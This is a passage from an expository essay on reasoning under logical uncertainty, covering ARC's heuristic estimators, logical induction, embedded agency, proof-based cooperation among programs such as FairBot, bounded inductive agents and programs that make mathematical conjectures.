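If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that most experts think is false. At 99%, the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits of its input unchanged and has no other visible structure. The expected number of inputs that break the property is then one, and the chance that none does is about 37%. The program must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property. The same advice may lead it to accept others that don't, so the advice, unlike a proof, can be misleading evidence.

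An earlier version used circuits that output 1 for every input. It was too easy, because a program could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any advice about the circuit's structure. The Alignment Research Center expects that even the final version, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

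Some coincidences are expected by chance and need no explanation. If 10 bits can describe 1,024 possible coincidences, and each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the 2024 paper, explains that the principle covers only coincidences that happen much more often than such a count predicts. This replaces Gowers's judgement about which statements are natural with a measure of their description length. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a 2025 follow-up post, argues that a further plausible assumption would yield a stronger version of the conjecture.

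### Estimates that do better than sampling

The centre wants heuristic estimators mainly for studying neural networks. Tests on sample inputs can easily miss a very rare catastrophic failure, and formal proofs about large networks seem infeasible. An estimator that used the network's internal structure might give the probability of such a failure before anyone had seen one.

Recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares estimators with random sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that whenever a quantity can be estimated by sampling, some method that analyses the structure does at least as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, illustrates the difference with an average from number theory. The average is taken over all numbers up to 2^30, about 1.07 billion, where each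 number has the value 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

Suppose the values of 1,000 randomly sampled numbers add up to −40. Sampling estimates the average value as −40/1,000 = −0.04, assuming the other numbers are similar. Alternatively, we can presume that every value averages 0 and is unrelated to the others. The 1,000 known values then change the expected total by −40 and the rest are still expected to contribute 0, so the estimated average over all 2^30 numbers is −40/2^30, or about −0.00000004. The true average is very close to 0, so the second estimate is much better.

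Pólya's conjecture concerns these same values, and Tanaka's counterexample lies within this range. The conjecture is that the sum of the values up to n is never positive for n ≥ 2. If the values behaved like coin tosses, the sum would rise above 0 infinitely often with probability 1. The presumption of independence therefore counted against the conjecture throughout its 900 million successes. However, a sum of coin tosses would stay at or below 0 for that long only about once in 38,000 attempts, which suggests that the coin-toss argument missed something. The standard formula for the sum contains a term of about −0.68√n that the argument left out. This term usually keeps the sum negative, but fluctuations in the formula occasionally outweigh it.

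The clearest success so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). It concerns a basic type of neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. When the layers are wide, propagating cumulants through them estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The paper also makes the bolder conjecture that structural analysis can match any method of estimation if one knows how training produced the weights. If this is true, it would be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

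A network with random weights has no learned structure to find, so this result does not address the harder half of the problem. In the personal account, the researcher admits that the centre does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it in an estimate. Another possible obstacle, according to Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, is that some facts, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess, may have no explanation beyond an observed average.

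### Heuristic arguments and Crane's evidence

Like a piece of evidence in Crane's sense, a heuristic argument is a formal object that supports a claim without proving it and records the reasons for that support. The two differ in how new information affects them.

Let A be the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x, and let π be the argument for it from the density of the primes. A good estimator would assign A a probability of 1 given π alone, and 0 given both π and the proof that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The argument π is still one of the estimator's arguments in the second case, but it no longer affects the estimate. If π were a member of Prob(A), the same proof would produce a contradiction, because Crane's rules allow no evidence for a refuted claim.

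An estimator could also give a probability of 0.9 to each of the ten claims that the distant digit of π is not 0, not 1 and so on up to 9. It would give their conjunction a probability of 0 once it had the short proof that they cannot all be true. In Crane's system, evidence for any of these claims amounts to a proof of it.

One rule in Crane's system is vague, but the system has the advantage of already existing. A heuristic estimator with all the desired properties is still only a specification, even after the later results.

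The estimates also omit something mathematicians care about, which is the chance that a further argument will overturn them. The claim about consecutive primes had an estimated probability of exactly 1 until someone considered even numbers. Goldbach's conjecture has a probability within 10^−23 of 1 on the arguments given here, so the chance that a further argument will overturn this estimate is now almost the only doubt left.

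## How a reasoning agent can use belief in unproven claims

People often have to act on a mathematical claim before anyone has proved or refuted it. For example, a bank that encrypts its messages relies on certain problems being too hard for anyone to solve quickly, although no one has proved that they are. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simpler case, restated here in terms of money. An agent, which may be a person or a program, can choose either 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard decision theory assumes logical omniscience, so it can only recommend computing the digit and taking the better option, but nobody can compute that digit. If the agent cannot predict the digit, a credence of 1/2 that it is 1 makes the ticket worth 50 cents on average, so the agent should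 take the 60 cents.

### Computing or betting

The decision is harder when the agent could afford the computation. Suppose that the ticket is for a much earlier digit, which somebody will compute for 10 cents, and that the agent has a credence of p that it is 1. Without the computation, the agent can expect p dollars from the ticket or 60 cents for certain. With it, the agent takes the ticket if the digit is 1 and the 60 cents otherwise, which is worth

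p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p dollars,

less the fee.

| Credence that the digit is 1 | Best bet without computing | Computing first, after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.60 | $0.54 |
| 0.5 | $0.60 | $0.70 |
| 0.6 | $0.60 | $0.74 |
| 0.95 | $0.95 | $0.88 |

The computation is worth paying 10 cents for only if p is between 0.25 and about 0.83. Outside that range, its result is too unlikely to change the agent's choice.

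*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces this kind of reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 distinguished perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes the cost of thinking into account. Agents often don't know that cost beforehand. Logical induction does not provide useful estimates of how much computation a task will need, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

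### Agents inside the world they reason about

Logical uncertainty also affects decisions that do not seem to be about mathematics. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game that he can hold entirely in his head. He may not know which game it is, but he knows what every possible game would do if he pressed a given button. Emmy is part of the world she acts in, which is much larger than she is. Even if she knew its physical laws and starting state exactly, she could not work out most of the consequences.

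An agent finds it harder to learn from observation when it has not worked out what its hypotheses predict. Under Bayes' rule, an observation supports the hypothesis that gave it the higher probability. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two hypotheses, H and K. According to K, a lamp is equally likely to flash red or green. According to H, a long calculation fixes the colour, but the agent has not done it and so considers both colours equally likely under H too. When the lamp flashes red, the agent's credences do not change. If it then finishes the calculation and finds that H predicted red, its credence in H should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, although it has observed nothing new. Einstein's calculation about Mercury, which Garber discussed, had the same kind of effect.

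Demski and Garrabrant report that it works badly for an agent to start with credences in mathematical sentences and apply Bayes' rule whenever somebody proves a theorem. Because computable credences cannot be coherent, the agent does not start with even one correct hypothesis, and its credences can swing widely as theorems accumulate. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt to do better.

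### Programs that read each other's source code

Some agents avoid credences and act only on what they can prove. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that play the game after reading each other's source code. Each program either cooperates or defects. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player that cannot affect the other's choice always does better by defecting.

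A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would stop cooperating if someone added a comment to one copy. Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot instead cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if A is provable, then A is true", then PA proves A. Let A be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If A had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate too, so A would be true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves A, and both programs cooperate.

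FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. A more careful version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, which it needs to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because PA has no proof that such a program cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without the added axiom.

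These programs search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) analyses versions that stop at proofs of length k, and two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit k as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have checked a theory of such programs in Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), but some of their results still depend on unproven assumptions about proof lengths.

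Levine notes that FairBot makes only a yes-or-no distinction, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence. Suppose an opponent runs the other player's program and copies its choice, but always defects if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7. A FairBot with limited time finds no proof that this opponent will cooperate, so it defects and gets 1. An agent with a credence of 0.9 that the digit is not 7 would expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and would get 1 from defecting.

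In general, let a be the agent's credence that the opponent will cooperate if the agent does, and b its credence that the opponent will cooperate if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2a on average, and defecting is worth 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b. The agent should therefore cooperate if

a − b > 1/2.

For the opponent that copies, a is 0.9 and b is 0. For one that cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, a and b are both 0.9, so the agent should defect. High confidence that the opponent will cooperate is therefore not enough reason to cooperate. Unlike FairBot, an agent that cooperates on this basis will sometimes get 0.

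Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive a probability distribution over their opponent's possible programs instead of the opponent's actual code. The distribution represents uncertainty about which program one faces, not about what a known program will do. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information about the opponent led to more cooperation.

### Actions that the agent will not take

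An agent that is going to cooperate still needs a value for b, its credence about what would happen if it defected. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an action divides the probability of both by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not defect, this gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant show that proofs do not solve this problem. Their agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

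Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because an if-then statement with a false condition is true in classical logic. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can verify this argument, so it proves P by Löb's theorem, which is also the theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

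An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices instead of proofs has a similar problem. A bet on what will happen if the agent takes the $10 is void if it takes the $5. If a wrong price for that bet makes the agent always take the $5, no trader can profit by correcting the price.

An agent could occasionally take each action at random, without being able to predict when. Taking the $5 in 1% of cases would cost it an average of 5 cents per choice. However, the agent may learn from these trials only what happens when an action is unexpected. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would not hire an applicant whose code included a policy of stealing.

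### Judging an agent by its choices

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid specifying what reward an agent would have received from options it did not choose. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In round t, it chooses an option, estimates the reward as e_t, and then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1.

They compare the agent with a set of *hypotheses*, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward h_t. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

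- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the average of e_t − r_t is at most 0.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r_t − h_t over those tests, and it must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

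In the example of the two bills, the $5 counts as a reward of 0.5 and the $10 as 1. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. If the agent always took the $5, its average estimate could not stay above 0.5, so the hypothesis would repeatedly promise more than the agent estimated, and the agent would have to test it by taking the $10. Each test would pay exactly what the hypothesis promised, so the hypothesis's record would stay at 0 and the agent would have no grounds to reject it. An agent that meets both conditions must therefore take the $10 in nearly every round.

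Bets on π work similarly. In round t, the agent chooses between a sure payment x_t and a ticket that pays 1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x_t, a promise that always holds. Another always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the tickets pay 0.5 on average, so 1,000 tests should raise this hypothesis's record by about 10. The agent can reject either hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimate must eventually be at least the larger of x_t and 0.49. Repeating the argument with promises closer to 0.5 shows that the agent must earn at least the larger of x_t and 0.5 on average. It can do this only by taking the ticket when x_t is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above, with exceptions that become rare.

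Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit over time, so it can keep bidding. But all the allowances together total only about 24 over the first million rounds, which limits the agent's average overestimation to about 0.00002.

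The agent needs slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. Apart from trivial cases, no agent can cover every hypothesis that runs within a time limit and stay within that limit itself.

This agent estimates only the reward from its own choice and, unlike a logical inductor, does not assign credences to sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make its beliefs coherent. They don't offer odds on Goldbach's conjecture and maintain that no theory of this kind could. Like logical induction, their theory describes only long-run behavior. In the π example, the positions pass 10^100 at round 333, and the criterion would allow any choices in the first 333 rounds.

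When two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. But the criterion also allows almost any other pattern of play in which each agent averages more than 1, the payoff it can guarantee itself by defecting.

### Programs that make conjectures

An agent that does mathematics also has to decide which claims to work on. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe a general design for programs that do this. The program proposes a claim, tries to prove it within a time limit, learns from the attempt and decides which results to keep.

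The simplest way to propose claims is to use unsound rules of deduction, which can lead from true statements to false ones. One such rule turns a theorem "if A, then B" into the conjecture "if B, then A". From Pythagoras's theorem, it gives the true claim that any triangle with a² + b² = c² has a right angle. Another theorem is that if n is prime, then n divides 2^n − 2. The converse holds for every n from 2 to 340 but fails at 341, which is 11 × 31.

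Barkeshli and colleagues expect such rules, used in the right contexts, to produce true statements much more often than chance would, but they give no measurements. The rules are better suited to suggesting conjectures than to justifying them. Crane's system, for example, could not treat the rules' results as evidence, for the same reason it could not include Pólya's pattern.

The other method is to generalise from examples. A program collects objects of some kind, such as graphs (networks of points and lines), and looks for properties they all share. Graffiti, an early program of this type, proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, and its conjectures led to many published papers. The most recent version also searches for new graphs that might refute a conjecture. The same examples can fit incompatible generalisations, as Gowers's altered version of Goldbach's conjecture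 shows, so these programs also favour simple statements.

Two newer systems, Minimo and Fermat, build conjectures from what they have already proved and then try to prove them. Fermat, for instance, may replace a variable in a theorem with a fixed value. So far, these systems have found theorems only in arithmetic and other elementary subjects. They need conjectures that are neither trivial nor out of reach, so Minimo uses information from its prover to help choose them.

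Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether mathematics could do without conjectures. They imagine a machine powerful enough to answer hard questions directly with a proof or a refutation. Such a machine would not need credences to choose its next problem, but an agent with limited resources does.

### The chance of a proof and the chance of truth

The length of proof a prover can find within a given budget depends on how it searches. If it has ten choices at each step, finding a 20-step proof by trying everything takes about 10^20 attempts. Searching forwards from known results and backwards from the claim until the two searches meet takes about 2 × 10^10. The time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so doubling the budget adds only a fixed amount to the length of proof the prover can find.

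Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, proposes measuring a prover M by

p_M(T | B) = the probability that M proves statement T within budget B.

The machine's "horizon" is the set of statements for which this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 0.5. Runge wants to use these measurements to track the progress of a shared mathematical AI system. That system does not yet exist, and he has not defined the unit of computation for the budget.

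For his measurements, T is a result that mathematicians already know but that M has not seen. T is therefore normally a proved theorem, with a credence near 1 whatever p_M(T | B) is. A low value shows that T is hard for M to prove, not that T is doubtful. To apply the measure to an open conjecture, one would have to guess its value from M's success on similar theorems, but open conjectures are probably harder.

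The two probabilities can be very far apart. The claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is not 7 has a credence of 0.9, but the chance that any existing machine will prove it is practically 0. The same goes for its negation, so the chances of proof for a claim and its negation need not add up to 1. If a prover accepts only correct proofs, the credence in a claim T should satisfy

P(M proves T) ≤ P(T) ≤ 1 − P(M refutes T).

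If an agent assigns a 30% chance to a proof of T and a 10% chance to a refutation, its credence in T can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. These limits work like belief and plausibility in Dempster-Shafer theory.

In Adamczewski's test, even the best model left about 70% of the conjectures unsettled. What its failures suggest about them depends on whether they would have been easier to prove or to refute. Suppose a conjecture has a credence of 0.5. If it is true, a search has a 10% chance of finding a proof, and if it is false, the search has an 80% chance of finding a counterexample. If the search finds neither, the credence should rise to

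(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

If the 10% and 80% were the other way round, the same failure would reduce the credence to 0.18.

A search can therefore be worth paying for even if it will probably not produce a proof. Suppose that the agent again has to choose between 60 cents and a $1 ticket, which now pays if this conjecture is true. Without a search, it should take the 60 cents. With the search from the first case, it has a 5% chance of a proof, which makes the ticket worth $1, and a 40% chance of a counterexample, after which it takes the 60 cents. In the other 55% of cases, it takes the ticket at a credence of 0.82. On average it can expect

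0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.82 = 0.74 dollars,

so the search is worth up to 14 cents, although it has only a 5% chance of finding a proof.
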